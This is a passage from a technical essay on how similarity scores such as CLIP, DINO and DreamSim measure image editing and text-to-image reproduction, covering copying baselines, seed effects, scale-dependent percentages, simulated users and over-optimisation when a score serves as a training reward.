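If $f$ is 0.1 and $e$ is 0.36, both invented values, the copy has a distance of 0.036. An editor that made the change perfectly, with $a=0$, would still have a larger distance than the copy if it altered the remaining pixels by more than 0.04 on average. That is about ten brightness levels out of 255, which an editor might easily exceed by redrawing the whole picture in slightly different tones.

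People judged the editors quite differently, giving the MagicBrush editor an average of 61.7 and InstructPix2Pix 31.3 for edits from the MagicBrush dataset, on a scale from 0 (no success) to 100 (full success). An unedited picture would presumably get close to 0. Krojer and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.098 between CLIP similarity and human judgments of MagicBrush edits, and it dropped to zero for instructions about where objects should go. They conclude that such scores may reveal an editor that changes too much, as InstructPix2Pix does, but can't show which of two better editors follows instructions more accurately.

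CLIP and DINO similarity scores often miss fine details, so a small, correct edit could fail a test that requires the output to be closer to the correct edit than the input was. *ADIEE* (2025), which trains an automatic judge of edits, therefore rejects this as the only test. It uses the two scores only to find obvious failures, with thresholds set at the 5th percentile of the input images' scores.

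Another approach measures the *direction* of the change. CLIP Directional Similarity, which *Instruction-based Image Editing* calls arguably the most critical metric for this task, is

$$\frac{\Delta E_I\cdot\Delta E_T}{\|\Delta E_I\|\,\|\Delta E_T\|},$$

where $\Delta E_I$ is the change in the image embedding and $\Delta E_T$ is the change that the text describes. For an unedited picture, $\Delta E_I$ is zero and the formula has no value, so copying earns nothing. But a cosine ignores length. A barely visible change in the right direction can therefore score as well as a complete one.

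*Can VLMs Predict Future States?* (Qiu, Ziser and colleagues, 2025) also included a copying rule as a check. It scored highly on four metrics, including CLIP, and only GPT-4o reliably penalised it. GPT-4o gave each output one score for making the edit and another for visual consistency with the original, and the researchers kept the lower of the two. One of their own editors averaged 7.80 for consistency but 3.71 for making the edit, so scoring consistency alone would have made it look like a good editor.

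### Generators that paste the subject

In subject-driven generation, the user supplies a few photographs of a dog, for example, and asks for a picture of the same dog somewhere else. The photographs show the subject but not the picture the user wants. *DreamBooth* established the usual evaluation in 2022, with 30 subjects, 25 prompts for each, and four images per prompt, or 3,000 images in all. CLIP-I is the average similarity between the CLIP embeddings of generated images and those of real photographs of the subject. The DINO score is the same average computed with DINO embeddings. CLIP-T is the average cosine similarity between the CLIP embeddings of generated images and those of their prompts.

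Real photographs of the same subject average only 0.885 on CLIP-I and 0.774 on DINO when compared with one another, because the subject's pose and surroundings vary. This makes copying more profitable than honest success. Suppose a user supplies four photographs, and any two of them have a DINO cosine of 0.774. A genuine new photograph of the dog would also score about 0.774. A generator that pastes in one of the four gets a cosine of 1 with that photograph and 0.774 with the other three, for an average of

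$$\frac{1+3(0.774)}{4}\approx 0.83.$$

The pasted photograph beats a real picture of the right dog in the right place.

DreamBooth's results show a milder version of this. The method includes a training step to stop the model from copying the poses and backgrounds of the input photographs. With this step, the model drew the subject in more varied poses, but its DINO score fell from 0.712 to 0.684 and its CLIP-I score from 0.828 to 0.815. The paper describes this as slightly lower fidelity to the subject. Some of the drop may instead reflect less similarity to the original backgrounds, which the user had asked the model to leave out.

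Researchers therefore report CLIP-T alongside DINO and CLIP-I. *BLIP-Diffusion* (2023) explains that all three are necessary because a model that copies its training photographs gets high DINO and CLIP-I scores but a low CLIP-T score, while a model that has never seen the subject gets the opposite. *In-Loop Model Adaptation with Coupled Latent-Noise Guidance for High-Fidelity Subject-Driven Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) reports 0.836 on CLIP-I, 0.742 on DINO and 0.285 on CLIP-T. Its similarity scores are higher than DreamBooth's 2022 results with Stable Diffusion, but its images match the prompt less closely (0.285 against 0.305 on CLIP-T). Copying would produce this pattern, but so could differences in the underlying models or the number of photographs, and the average scores can't distinguish between these explanations.

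### DreamBench++ and human ratings

*DreamBench++* (Peng, Cui and colleagues, 2024) compared these scores with human ratings on a larger and more varied collection of 150 reference images and 1,350 prompts. Seven trained annotators rated the output of seven models from 0 to 4, separately for how well it preserved the subject or style and how well it followed the prompt. At least two annotators rated each image. The table rescales the average human ratings to between 0 and 1. Its fourth column gives the correlation between DINO scores and human preservation ratings on individual images.

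| Model | Preservation, people | Preservation, DINO | DINO's correlation with people | Prompt following, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IP-Adapter-Plus | 0.755 | 0.834 | −0.04 | 0.541 |
| DreamBooth LoRA | 0.571 | 0.628 | 0.47 | 0.821 |
| IP-Adapter | 0.570 | 0.667 | 0.06 | 0.688 |
| BLIP-Diffusion | 0.513 | 0.649 | 0.16 | 0.577 |
| DreamBooth | 0.453 | 0.544 | 0.55 | 0.679 |
| Emu2 | 0.410 | 0.539 | 0.72 | 0.641 |
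| Textual Inversion | 0.316 | 0.437 | 0.50 | 0.604 |

DINO ranks the seven averages much as people do, with a rank correlation of 0.89. On single images, its agreement with human ratings ranges from quite good to almost none. It hardly tracks the ratings for IP-Adapter-Plus, IP-Adapter and BLIP-Diffusion, although two people's ratings of these models' images correlate at about 0.6. CLIP does only a little better for these three, with correlations of 0.13 to 0.27. Peng and colleagues observe that DINO scores are higher for images that keep the subject's overall shape, and depend little on colour, texture and faces. If nearly every image from a model has the right general shape, DINO scores may do little to distinguish a good likeness from a poor one.

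The first row of the table also shows that even a perfect measure of subject preservation would mislead about user satisfaction. IP-Adapter-Plus preserved subjects best according to both DINO and human raters, but the raters scored it worst at following the prompt. For example, a user who asked for their dog on the moon may have received an accurate image of the dog on the sofa from the reference photo.

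Peng and colleagues treat a high ratio of preservation to prompt following as a warning sign of copying. The ratio is 2.02 for IP-Adapter-Plus and at most 1.11 for any other model. They rank the models by the product of the two average scores, which drops IP-Adapter-Plus from first place to fifth. Both calculations use ratings from GPT-4o, which scores this model's prompt following lower than people do. Multiplying the human ratings instead puts the model second, so the penalty for copying depends heavily on whether GPT-4o or people do the rating.

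Other researchers measure copying directly. *Squeezing Capacity from Multimodal Large Language Models for Subject-driven Generation* (2026) calls it a common failure and measures how far the subject has turned between the reference and the output. A model that always keeps the original viewpoint is probably copying the reference. *AnyPhoto* (2026), which generates group photographs, uses facial similarity to a real photograph of the requested scene as its main score, because similarity to the separate reference photographs of each person can reward pasted faces even when the prompt implies a new expression. It also reports whether the generated face is closer to the reference or to the face in the real photograph. Both measures require an existing photograph of the requested scene.

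### Both requirements in the same image

Averages can hide copying even when researchers report all of them. An editor might return the input unchanged half of the time and, the other half, make the requested change but replace the scene. It never satisfies anyone, yet it preserves 50% of the pictures and makes 50% of the edits, and the product of the two rates is 0.25. An editor that does both on half of its pictures and neither on the rest gets the same figures, although it satisfies half its users.

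Some benchmarks combine scores so that a strong one can't make up for a weak one. *MultiHuman-Testbench* (2025) does this with its scores for preserving people's identities and matching the prompt, and *Hierarchical Concept-to-Appearance Guidance for Multi-Subject Image Generation* (2026) takes the geometric mean of its scores for prompt following and subject consistency.

Zhan, Gu and Fang (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About Emotion Editing*, use a stricter rule, which requires both successes in one image. Their task is to change the emotion that a picture conveys, for instance from sadness to awe, while keeping the scene. For output $i$, let $s_i$ be 1 if a classifier assigns the requested emotion to it and 0 otherwise, and let $v_i$ be its DINO similarity to the original. The joint success rate is

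$$\text{joint success rate}=\frac{\text{number of outputs with both } s_i=1 \text{ and } v_i\ge\tau}{\text{number of all outputs}},$$

where the threshold $\tau$ is the lowest similarity that counts as keeping the scene. The editor that alternates between copying and replacing the scene would get 0, provided none of the copies already conveyed the right emotion.

On 400 editing requests, InstructPix2Pix had by far the highest DINO similarity of the eight methods, at 0.948, but the classifier found the requested emotion in only 53.5% of its outputs. Zhan and colleagues' own method averaged 0.862 for similarity and reached 91.75% emotional accuracy, and 83.25% of its outputs met both the similarity and emotion requirements at a threshold of 0.80. When they removed a part of the training that limits visual change, emotional accuracy stayed almost the same, at 91.0%, but the share of outputs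 meeting both requirements fell to 75.5%.

An editor can still get some credit on this measure by returning the original image unchanged. A companion analysis in the paper describes 400 pairs, apparently the same ones, and in 155 of them the original and desired images share the same main emotion. If the classifier agreed with those labels, an editor that did nothing would succeed on about 39% of requests at every threshold, a higher emotional accuracy than three of the eight methods achieved. Raising the threshold also favours cautious editors, and InstructPix2Pix leads at the strictest thresholds. Researchers could correct for this by including the unedited input as a competitor, as Krojer and colleagues did, or by leaving out requests that the unedited input already satisfies.

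The test is also limited as evidence about users. Zhan and colleagues selected the 400 requests after the fact from a much larger dataset, which could make some methods look better than they are, and the emotion scores come from a classifier rather than from people who looked at the pictures. Joint success better summarizes whether an editor did what the user asked, but the people who might have wanted the edits never rated them.

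### When the instruction fixes the goal

Much of this criticism is weaker when researchers ask people to reproduce a target image. The instruction specifies one image, so a different but equally attractive picture is a worse result. The system has no reference image to paste, and if it somehow produced an exact copy, it would have done what the participant was trying to do. If the target contains a badly drawn hand, the result should too. Participants may disagree about how much each difference matters, but they can't reasonably say they were told to draw the misspelt name.

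This defence works for claims about the task. If people get closer to their targets with one system than with another, the first system is better at helping people reproduce images, at least images like those in the test. The defence is weaker for claims about satisfaction, because participants are following an instruction instead of pursuing their own goals, and they can follow it perfectly and still dislike the picture.

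How well such results apply to ordinary use depends on how specific the user's wishes are. Someone trying to recreate a lost photograph, or to match a drawing that a client has already approved, is in nearly the same position as a participant. The woman with the birthday card is less like a participant, because a perfect copy of what she imagined would probably delight her, but so might several pictures with low similarity scores. The newsletter editor would accept images that have little in common beyond a lighthouse and evening light, so the distance to any one of them is mostly unrelated to the editor's satisfaction.

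Large mismatches are more informative than small ones across this range. Simonen and colleagues' participants were clearly unhappy with images that visibly departed from the prompt, and a picture with no lighthouse would disappoint the newsletter editor too. A similarity score can therefore help identify complete failures in ordinary use, even where it can't rank acceptable results. Jahani and colleagues found that rewritten prompts hurt copying but not logo design, which suggests that using the score for more than this is risky.

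Researchers could test the ideal-point assumption by asking people to bring a picture of what they want and work towards it with a text-to-image system. Each person would then choose between that picture and their best output. If the assumption held, nobody would prefer the output. The share of people who did would indicate how often the supposed target was only a starting point.

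## What a difference between two similarity scores means

If one text-to-image system has an average similarity score of 0.72 and another has 0.70, the comparison is fair only if a gain of 0.02 reflects about the same increase in user satisfaction wherever it occurs. A score can violate this condition even if it ranks the images for every target exactly as the user would.

### Turning a distance into points

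Vodrahalli and Zou's game shows how many decisions can go into the units of a score. Vodrahalli and Zou rescale the CLIP embeddings of the target and the output to length 1, take the straight-line distance $d$ between them, and compute

$$\text{score} = 179.1 - 150.3\,d.$$

Anything below 0 becomes 0, and anything above 100 becomes 100. Since $d=\sqrt{2-2\cos\theta}$, each cosine corresponds to one score.

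| Cosine with the target | Distance | Score before clipping | Score after clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 29 | 29 |
| 0.7 | 0.77 | 63 | 63 |
| 0.9 | 0.45 | 112 | 100 |

Raising the cosine from 0.5 to 0.7 adds 34 points to the score, while going from 0.7 to 0.9 adds 49, or 37 after the score is clipped at 100. Every cosine above about 0.86 scores 100, so a good likeness and an exact copy get the same score on this scale.

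The two constants come from a linear regression on images for only five targets. Images generated from the target's own prompt with a different seed counted as 1, images from people's prompts as 0.5, and images from unrelated prompts as 0. Nobody rated these images, and a person's best and worst attempts both counted as 0.5. A score of 50 therefore means roughly "as close as a typical attempt in the trial data", and there is no reason to think it means half the satisfaction of a score of 100.

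### A separate scale for each target

Because the game fixes the seed, even the target's original prompt may produce a rather different picture. Vodrahalli and Zou correct for this by multiplying all the scores for a target by a constant, chosen so that the original prompt's own output scores exactly 100. If $d_k$ is the distance between target $k$ and that output, the score before clipping simplifies to

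$$100\times\frac{1.19-d}{1.19-d_k},$$

where 1.19 is 179.1 divided by 150.3. The zero point is the same distance for every target, but the distance that earns 100 differs.

Suppose the original prompt produces an image whose cosine similarity to the target is 0.9 for a picture of a lighthouse but only 0.7 for a picture of a crowded market. Without the adjustment, a player who typed the original prompt would score 100 for the lighthouse but 63 for the market, which is below the 81 to 100 band that the researchers treat as adequate. With the adjustment, the player would score 100 for both.

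The same resemblance now earns different scores, however. An attempt with a cosine of 0.6 gets 40 points for the lighthouse and 71 for the market. To reach 81, a player needs a cosine of about 0.83 for the lighthouse but only 0.64 for the market. The adjusted score is a reasonable measure of how well someone did compared with the original prompt. It is a worse measure of satisfaction, because a person who really wanted the market picture would have no reason to be content with a looser likeness. (FashionEdit has the opposite problem, since it applies one threshold to every photograph.)

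The adjustment also depends on how good the original prompt is. For the Wikipedia pictures, that prompt was the caption, which may say where a photograph was taken without describing what it looks like. A poor caption gives a large $d_k$ and makes 100 easier to reach. This might partly explain why real images seemed more steerable than AI-generated ones. It probably isn't the whole reason, because the researchers reached the same conclusion from players' own ratings, which don't use this scale.

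None of this adjusts for differences between users. A ten-point difference in score might matter a lot to one player and hardly at all to another. The paid version of the game has about 33 self-rated images per player, so a researcher could at least check whether ratings rise with the score at the same rate for every player. But the players had probably seen their scores, which would make the players look more alike than they are.

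### Seeds and the highest score within reach

*Prompt Pirates Need a Map* (Mächtle, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) finds that CLIP, LPIPS and a pixel-style error computed on compressed images all change more with a new seed than with new style words in the prompt. How an experimenter handles seeds therefore affects how high a user can score.

| Study | Seed for users' images | Result of typing the target's original prompt |
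|---|---|---|
| *A Picture is Worth a Thousand Prompts?* | The same as the target's | An exact copy |
| Vodrahalli and Zou | One per target, which differs from the seed of an AI-generated target | The same imperfect match every time, counted as 100 |
| Vafa and colleagues | A new random seed for each attempt | A different image every time |
| Jahani and colleagues | Random, with scores averaged over ten images | Not applicable, as the targets are stock images |

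Scores in *A Picture is Worth a Thousand Prompts?* differed systematically between targets, even though using each target's own seed made a perfect match possible for all of them. In the paper's statistical model, the standard deviation between target prompts was about 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is larger than the average gain of 0.053 over ten attempts. The standard deviation between participants was about 0.045. So a participant with a high average may have had easier targets, more skill, or both.

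With random seeds, even a user who guesses the original prompt word for word will normally fail to reproduce the target image. Better wording alone therefore cannot fully close the steerability gap that Vafa and colleagues measure. That would also take the right seed, and the version of Stable Diffusion in their seed experiment has 4,294,967,294 of them. They defend using random seeds on the grounds that ordinary users don't know the right seed either, which is fair if the aim is to describe ordinary use. But a low score is then not necessarily evidence of a bad prompt, or of a model that misunderstands prompts.

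This handicap varies by target. Vodrahalli and Zou ran each target's prompt with many seeds and found that targets with more varied results were also less steerable. For example, a plain drawing of a lighthouse may look much the same with any seed, while the stalls and people in a crowded market could appear anywhere.

Jahani and colleagues average each prompt's score over ten images, which reduces its random variation to about a third of what it would be with one image. However, chance still affects which prompts people write, because participants saw only one image per prompt. When that image happened to be better than the prompt's average, they tended to keep more of the prompt and write a longer one next, and their next attempt also tended to score higher.

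Over a large enough benchmark, the differences between individual seeds mostly average out. *VisualPrompter* (2025) reports almost the same average scores for five different seeds on more than a thousand prompts. However, its scores measure whether an image contains what the prompt describes, so a boat in an unexpected place doesn't lower them. It would lower the image's similarity to a target image, and averaging over more images doesn't remove such losses.

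Differences in target difficulty can also be much larger than the effect a researcher wants to measure. In Jahani and colleagues' experiment, the average cosine for the 15 stock images ranged from 0.669 to 0.892, a spread nearly 14 times the difference of 0.0164 between DALL-E 2 and DALL-E 3. They assigned targets at random and compared the models on the same ones, so this spread didn't bias their comparison. But if one experiment reports 0.75 and another reports 0.80 on different pictures, target difficulty could account for the difference.

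### Limiting a model to one, two or three seeds

Vafa and colleagues tested the effect of seeds directly by creating restricted versions of one model, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo. The one-seed version generated every image, including the target, from the same seed. The two-seed version generated the target from one seed and each attempt from either seed at random. They asked people to reproduce targets with these two versions, a three-seed version, and the ordinary model.

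People's images were closer to their targets, by average DreamSim score, when the model had fewer seeds. This was because each attempt was more likely to start from the same noise as the target, not because the model had become better at following instructions. The chance of starting from the same noise was 100% with one seed, a half with two, a third with three if the same rule applied, and almost zero with the ordinary model.

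To measure the effect of the restriction, the researchers took 50 images generated by models outside the Stable Diffusion family and looked for the closest match each version could produce. They couldn't try every possible prompt, so they had a language model write slight variations of the original, tried up to 30 combinations of prompt and seed, and kept the best DreamSim score. The versions with fewer seeds matched these images less closely.

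The search may somewhat overstate how much worse the best match is with one seed than with three. For the same set of prompts, three seeds give three times as many combinations as one, up to the limit of 30. If the search tried fewer combinations for the one-seed version, the best match would tend to be worse for that reason alone. The direction of the result is hardly in doubt, since removing seeds can only remove images from the range a model can produce.

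### How much of an improvement comes from trying again

The best of several attempts usually scores higher than the first, even if the user learns nothing. The table shows how far the best score should exceed the average if someone submits the same prompt repeatedly and the scores are normally distributed across seeds.

| Number of images | Expected lead of the best over the average, in standard deviations |
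|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 20 | 1.87 |

If a system's images have an average score of 0.65 and a standard deviation of 0.05, the best of five will score about 0.71. With the same average but more variation, the best score would be higher, so two systems with equal averages can have quite different best scores.

A user who keeps the best of five images is better off, but choosing the image by its similarity score makes that score exaggerate the benefit, because images whose scores are too high are more likely to be chosen. If the score's correlation with the user's judgment is 0.5, choosing the highest-scoring of five images raises the score by 1.16 standard deviations on average, but raises the user's expected judgment by only 0.58.

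To estimate how much people gain from extra tries alone, Vafa and colleagues compared them with a language model, GPT-4o, without showing it the target or any generated image. They sampled 100 sequences of five human attempts, gave GPT-4o only the first prompt from each, and had it write more detailed variations. They then compared the best DreamSim score among the resulting images with that of the person's first image, and counted the improvement as zero if no new image was closer to the target.

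The person, who could see the target and the results, made four rewrites. With the same number, the blind program achieved 52% of the human improvement, and with 20 it achieved 87%.

Luck may explain less than 52% of the human improvement, because some of GPT-4o's gain may come from better prompts. GPT-4o was told to add detail, and it may often have guessed correctly what a typical picture contains. Rerunning each person's first prompt unchanged with four new seeds would better isolate the effect of chance.

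People did learn something between their first and fifth attempts. In the comparison group for the test of user-chosen seeds, where seeds were random, the average DreamSim similarity rose about 9%, from 0.639 on first attempts to 0.695 on fifth attempts. Selecting the best images can't explain this rise, because the averages include everyone's fifth attempt, good or bad. The researchers report a much larger rise of 23% when they compare people's best attempts with their first.

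### Percentages that depend on the scale

Jahani and colleagues attribute 51% of the improvement from DALL-E 2 to DALL-E 3 to the model and 49% to changes in people's prompts. A split like this depends on the scale used to score similarity. For example, a new model might raise an image's cosine similarity to the target from 0.5 to 0.7, and a better prompt might then raise it to 0.9. The table shows the equivalent scores in Vodrahalli and Zou's game, before any adjustment for the target.

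| Scale | Old model, old prompt | New model, old prompt | New model, new prompt | Model's share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 50% |
| Game score, unclipped | 29 | 63 | 112 | 41% |
| Game score, clipped | 29 | 63 | 100 | 48% |

All three scales rank the same images in the same order. If we know only that a score ranks images correctly, we have no reason to prefer one of these percentages over the others.

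The steps in this example are much larger than the real ones. For a single image with a cosine near 0.78, converting a gain of 0.0164 from cosine to distance would change a 51% share by less than a percentage point, because the conversion is almost linear over such a small range. But researchers average over images with widely varying scores, and changing the scale gives some images more weight.

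The choice of score can change which system ranks higher. Suppose system A has a cosine of 0.72 on each of two targets, while system B has 0.5 on one and 0.9 on the other. System A has the higher average cosine, 0.72 against 0.70. System B has the higher unclipped game score, 70 against 67, but clipping lowers B's score to 64 and puts A ahead.

For example, in one robustness check, Jahani and colleagues standardised the cosines by subtracting the average for each combination of target and attempt number and dividing by the standard deviation. In another, they replaced CLIP with DreamSim. The published shares don't always add up to exactly 100%.

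| Measure | Share from the model | Share from changed prompts |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP cosine | 51% | 49% |
| CLIP cosine, standardised | 43% | 56% |
| DreamSim | 54% | 45% |

Standardising can't change the order of two images made for the same target on the same attempt, but it makes the prompts' share larger than the model's. The paper calls the result "quantitatively and qualitatively unchanged", which is reasonable for the claim that both the model and the prompts contributed, since that holds in every row, but not for a claim about which contributed more.

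Sampling error makes the split even less certain. The p-value of 0.024 for the prompts' contribution implies a 95% interval of roughly 0.001 to 0.015, out of a total gain of 0.0164. A manager choosing between paying for a new model and training staff to write prompts should not treat 51% and 49% as estimates of what each would be worth.

The same caution applies to the 58% of DALL-E 3's gain that disappeared when GPT-4 rewrote prompts, and to the blind program's 52% and 87%. Simple percentage increases have a similar problem. If DreamSim similarity rises from 0.60 to 0.738, it increases by 23%, while the corresponding distance falls from 0.40 to 0.262, or by about 35%.

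Counting how often one image is closer to the target than another avoids this difficulty, because the share stays the same under any rescaling that preserves the order. For example, annotators judged the fifth attempt closer than the first in 62% of cases, and that figure doesn't depend on whether distance is measured in cosines or points. However, this method counts a small improvement as much as a large one.

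### What a second score can confirm

Jahani and colleagues' results largely hold under a second similarity score, which is the usual reply to doubts about a scale. DALL-E 3 users did better than DALL-E 2 users by 0.19 standard deviations on CLIP and 0.24 on DreamSim, and under both scores the researchers attribute some of the gain to the model and some to the prompts. A quirk of CLIP's units is therefore unlikely to explain DALL-E 3's overall advantage.

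The CLIP and DreamSim scores have a correlation of 0.763 in this experiment, so they share about 58% of their variance. Some of that agreement probably comes from differences between targets, since a picture that is easy to copy tends to score well on both. DreamSim is also partly built from CLIP, so the two are not independent checks. They also rank some targets differently, and the stock image with the lowest average CLIP score was only the fifth hardest by DreamSim.

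Vafa and colleagues' results show that two scores can rank models in broadly the same order but differ in the size of the steps between them. On DreamSim, DALL-E 3's average was 0.10 higher than DALL-E 2's, and Flux-dev's was another 0.08 higher. On CLIP, the corresponding steps were 0.03 and 0.05. The step from DALL-E 2 to DALL-E 3 was therefore the larger of the two on DreamSim but the smaller on CLIP. However, each average has a standard error of about 0.01, so the two true steps could be equal on either score. DALL-E 2 was clearly last on both scores, but Flux-dev came first on DreamSim and Photon-flash on CLIP.

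## Similarity scores as simulated users and training rewards

When people try to reproduce a target image, they write the prompts themselves, and a program usually scores the results afterwards. An error in the score can then mislead the researchers, but it doesn't change the images. Errors can affect the images when the score takes over part of the person's role. A simulated user is a program that plays the user in an evaluation, usually with a hidden target image, and it may choose between outputs by their similarity scores. A training program can also use the score as a reward and adjust an image generator until its outputs score higher.

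### A simulated user that answers questions

Hahn, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Proactive Agents for Multi-Turn Text-to-Image Generation Under Uncertainty*, built agents at Google DeepMind that ask users what they want before drawing it. They tested the agents on a simulated user:

1. The researchers choose a target image and pair it with a short prompt, which names only the main elements, and a long, detailed caption.
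2. The agent sees the short prompt and asks a question, such as which cuisine a breakfast should come from.
3. A language model playing the user answers from the long caption.
4. The agent adds the answer to the prompt, and Imagen 3, Google's image model, draws a new image.
5. A program computes the cosine similarity between the DINOv2 embeddings of the new image and the target.

The conversation runs for 15 questions, which three agents choose in different ways. Ag1 keeps a list of things the picture might contain, with estimates such as a 35% chance of a fork on the breakfast table. For each uncertain attribute of an object, it multiplies the importance of the object, the importance of the attribute, the probability that the object appears, and the entropy of the attribute's possible values. It asks about the attribute with the largest product. Entropy is high when several values are about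 equally likely and zero when only one is possible, so the agent doesn't ask the colour of a cat that the user has already called black. Ag2 gives a similar list to a language model, which writes the question. Ag3's language model uses only the conversation and some brief guidelines.

The table gives the average DINOv2 similarity to the target after the last question. COCO and ImageInWords are existing collections of captioned images, and DesignBench is a set of 30 artistic scenes that the researchers assembled.

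| Method | COCO | ImageInWords | DesignBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short prompt, no questions | 0.517 | 0.515 | 0.544 |
| Ag1 | 0.627 | 0.555 | 0.594 |
| Ag2 | 0.614 | 0.565 | 0.642 |
| Ag3 | 0.658 | 0.588 | 0.692 |

The agents' advantage over the baseline is unsurprising, since they received 15 answers about the target and the baseline received none. The differences between the agents are more informative, because all three could ask the same number of questions.

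Imagen's images averaged 0.764 when it was given the complete DesignBench captions, which is a reasonable upper limit for these scores. Ag3 therefore got about two-thirds of the way from the short prompt's score to the full caption's. Ag3's images scored higher on VQAScore, which uses a vision-language model to check an image against the caption, averaging 0.95 out of 1. An image can evidently contain nearly everything in a long caption and still look rather different from the target.

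When to stop asking questions also depends on the score used. On ImageInWords, similarity to the target image kept rising through all 15 questions, while the text-based scores levelled off or fell after about ten. Neither result shows how many questions a real person would tolerate, because simulated users don't lose patience.

### What the human study validates

Hahn and colleagues also asked people to compare the final images. Three raters saw each target with four unlabelled images, one from each agent and one from the short prompt alone, and ranked them for content and for style. Hahn and colleagues report that the raters preferred the agents' images in more than 80% of about 550 cases.

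This result is less impressive than it sounds, because three of the four images came from agents, so a rater choosing at random would put an agent's image first 75% of the time. A clearer test would compare each agent with the baseline separately, where chance would give 50%.

The study supports the claim that the questions bring images closer to a target in people's judgment. It gives less support to using DINOv2 to choose between agents, because the 80% figure combines all three agents and doesn't show whether people would rank them as DINOv2 does.

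The study also can't validate the simulated user, because the raters judged images from conversations in which no person had taken part. The language model playing the user had a detailed caption to consult, but a real person may not know what the sky should look like until they see it, and a question about it might annoy them. Other raters read about 8,000 questions per agent and found problems with at most 14%. For Ag2 and Ag3, the most common complaint was that a question was too long, which would not have bothered the simulated user.

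In a separate survey of 143 people who regularly use text-to-image systems, 91% thought clarifying questions could help them. That figure includes the 31.5% who chose only "could help", and respondents saw pictures of the feature but didn't use it. A direct test of the simulated user would give real people the same targets and agents, and check whether their results ranked the agents in the same order as the simulated user's did.

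### Image steering with a simulated chooser

Vafa and colleagues used a simulated user to improve a system, then tested the system with real people. They wanted an alternative to rewriting prompts, since people often struggle to describe what is wrong with an image. In their method, image steering, the user writes one prompt and gets an image. Then, in each of four rounds, the system offers two variations and the user picks one or keeps the current image.

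Each variation comes from mixing the random noise behind the current image with fresh noise. If $z$ is the current noise and $\epsilon$ the fresh noise, the new noise is

$$z' = \frac{(1-s)\,z + s\,\epsilon}{\sqrt{(1-s)^2+s^2}},$$

where $s$ sets the size of the change and the denominator keeps the overall strength of the noise constant. At $s=0.1$, the new noise has a correlation of 0.99 with the old, so the picture should change only slightly. At $s=0.5$ the correlation is 0.71, and at $s=1$ the noise is entirely new.

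The best size of change probably differs between rounds. Large changes help a user whose picture has the wrong layout, but they would ruin a picture that is nearly right. Vafa and colleagues used reinforcement learning to choose among ten sizes for each round. Testing enough combinations on people would have been expensive, so they simulated the user with a program that was given the target image and always chose the image closest to it by DreamSim. The reward was the increase in DreamSim similarity from the first image to the last. Across 60,000 simulated sessions, the training program tried different sizes and increasingly favoured those that had earned high rewards.

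The researchers then recruited 500 people to reproduce target images with Stable Diffusion 1.4, using either text or one of two versions of image steering. Some targets came from ordinary image captions, and others showed geometric tile patterns, which are hard to describe. The table gives the average change in DreamSim similarity to the target from the first image to the last, and the share of cases in which similarity rose.

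| Method | Captioned images: gain | Captioned images: improved | Tile patterns: gain | Tile patterns: improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting the prompt | 0.025 | 54.7% | 0.029 | 56.2% |
| Image steering, untrained | 0.040 | 62.0% | 0.053 | 66.8% |
| Image steering, trained | 0.053 | 74.2% | 0.072 | 70.7% |

Trained image steering gained more than twice as much as prompt rewriting on both kinds of target. The contribution of the training itself is less certain. Training added 0.013 to the gain on captioned images, with a standard error of about 0.011, so the difference could be due to chance. On tile patterns, it added 0.019, with a standard error of about 0.009.

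The comparison may also be somewhat unfair to text prompting. People using image steering could reject both variations and keep the image they had, so they rarely had to end with one they thought was worse. People rewriting prompts got a new image every time, and the researchers counted the fifth even if the third was better. In Vafa and colleagues' main study, people's best text attempt improved on their first by much more than their last attempt did. Comparing the best text attempt with the final steered image would show how much of steering's advantage comes from being able to keep a good result.

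### DreamSim as both trainer and judge

DreamSim scores determined which images the simulated user picked, supplied the training reward, and measured the final results. If DreamSim gives too little weight to backgrounds, the simulated user would pick images with the right foreground, and training would favour sizes of change that produce them. The images real people made with the system would then score highly for the same reason, and a poor background would hardly lower the score.

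The design limits this problem. The real participants chose by eye, so DreamSim could affect their choices only through the kind of variations they were offered. The trained part could only select one of ten sizes in each of four rounds, and these 10,000 possible combinations leave little room to exploit DreamSim's errors. The untrained version, which did not use DreamSim, also had larger gains than rewriting prompts.

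Image steering therefore probably helped people get closer to their targets. The size of the benefit is harder to judge, because a DreamSim gain of 0.053 may not look twice as large to people as a gain of 0.025. Human ratings would settle this. Vafa and colleagues had already asked outside annotators whether people's fifth text attempt was closer to the target than their first, and could have asked the same question about the steered images. They could also have asked the 500 participants how satisfied they were.

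### Showing people their scores

A system could instead display the score and leave every decision to the user. In *A Picture is Worth a Thousand Prompts?*, seeing the score had no significant effect on how close students came to their targets (p = 0.151) or on how quickly they improved (p = 0.865).

This analysis covers only 15 students, because it leaves out the five who saw perceptual hash scores, so it could have missed a modest benefit. But a small effect is plausible, because a student can't tell from a rise from 0.62 to 0.64 whether the new hair colour or the new background helped, and can already see both changes. A training program can learn from such a small difference because it generates thousands of images and compares their scores, while the student has only ten.

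### How selection favours errors

A program that tries more images is more likely to find high scores, including undeserved ones. Suppose the true quality of a generator's ordinary images is spread evenly between 0 and 9, and the score measures it perfectly. One image in a thousand has a glitch that makes it worthless to the user, with a quality of 0, but gives it a score of 10. If a program generates $n$ images and keeps the one with the highest score, the chance that it keeps a glitch is $1-0.999^n$.

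| Images to choose from | Chance of keeping a glitch | Average score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 10 | 1% | 8.2 | 8.1 |
| 100 | 10% | 9.0 | 8.1 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 9.6 | 3.3 |
| 5,000 | 99% | 10.0 | 0.1 |

Choosing the highest-scoring of ten images works well here, but choosing from a thousand works very badly. The winning score keeps rising as the number of images grows, so nobody could tell from the score alone when the chosen images had started to get worse. Testing the score on a random sample of images would also give little warning, because it is right 99.9% of the time.

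This is over-optimisation. Errors less extreme than the glitch also cause it if they are larger than the real differences in quality among the highest-scoring images.

Training a generator on a score resembles choosing from a very large number of images, with the difference that each choice also changes what the generator produces next. A common method is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The generator makes a group of images from one prompt, and each image $i$ receives an advantage,

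$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\text{mean}(R)}{\text{standard deviation}(R)},$$

where $R_i$ is its reward. Training then makes images with positive advantages more likely and those with negative ones less likely.

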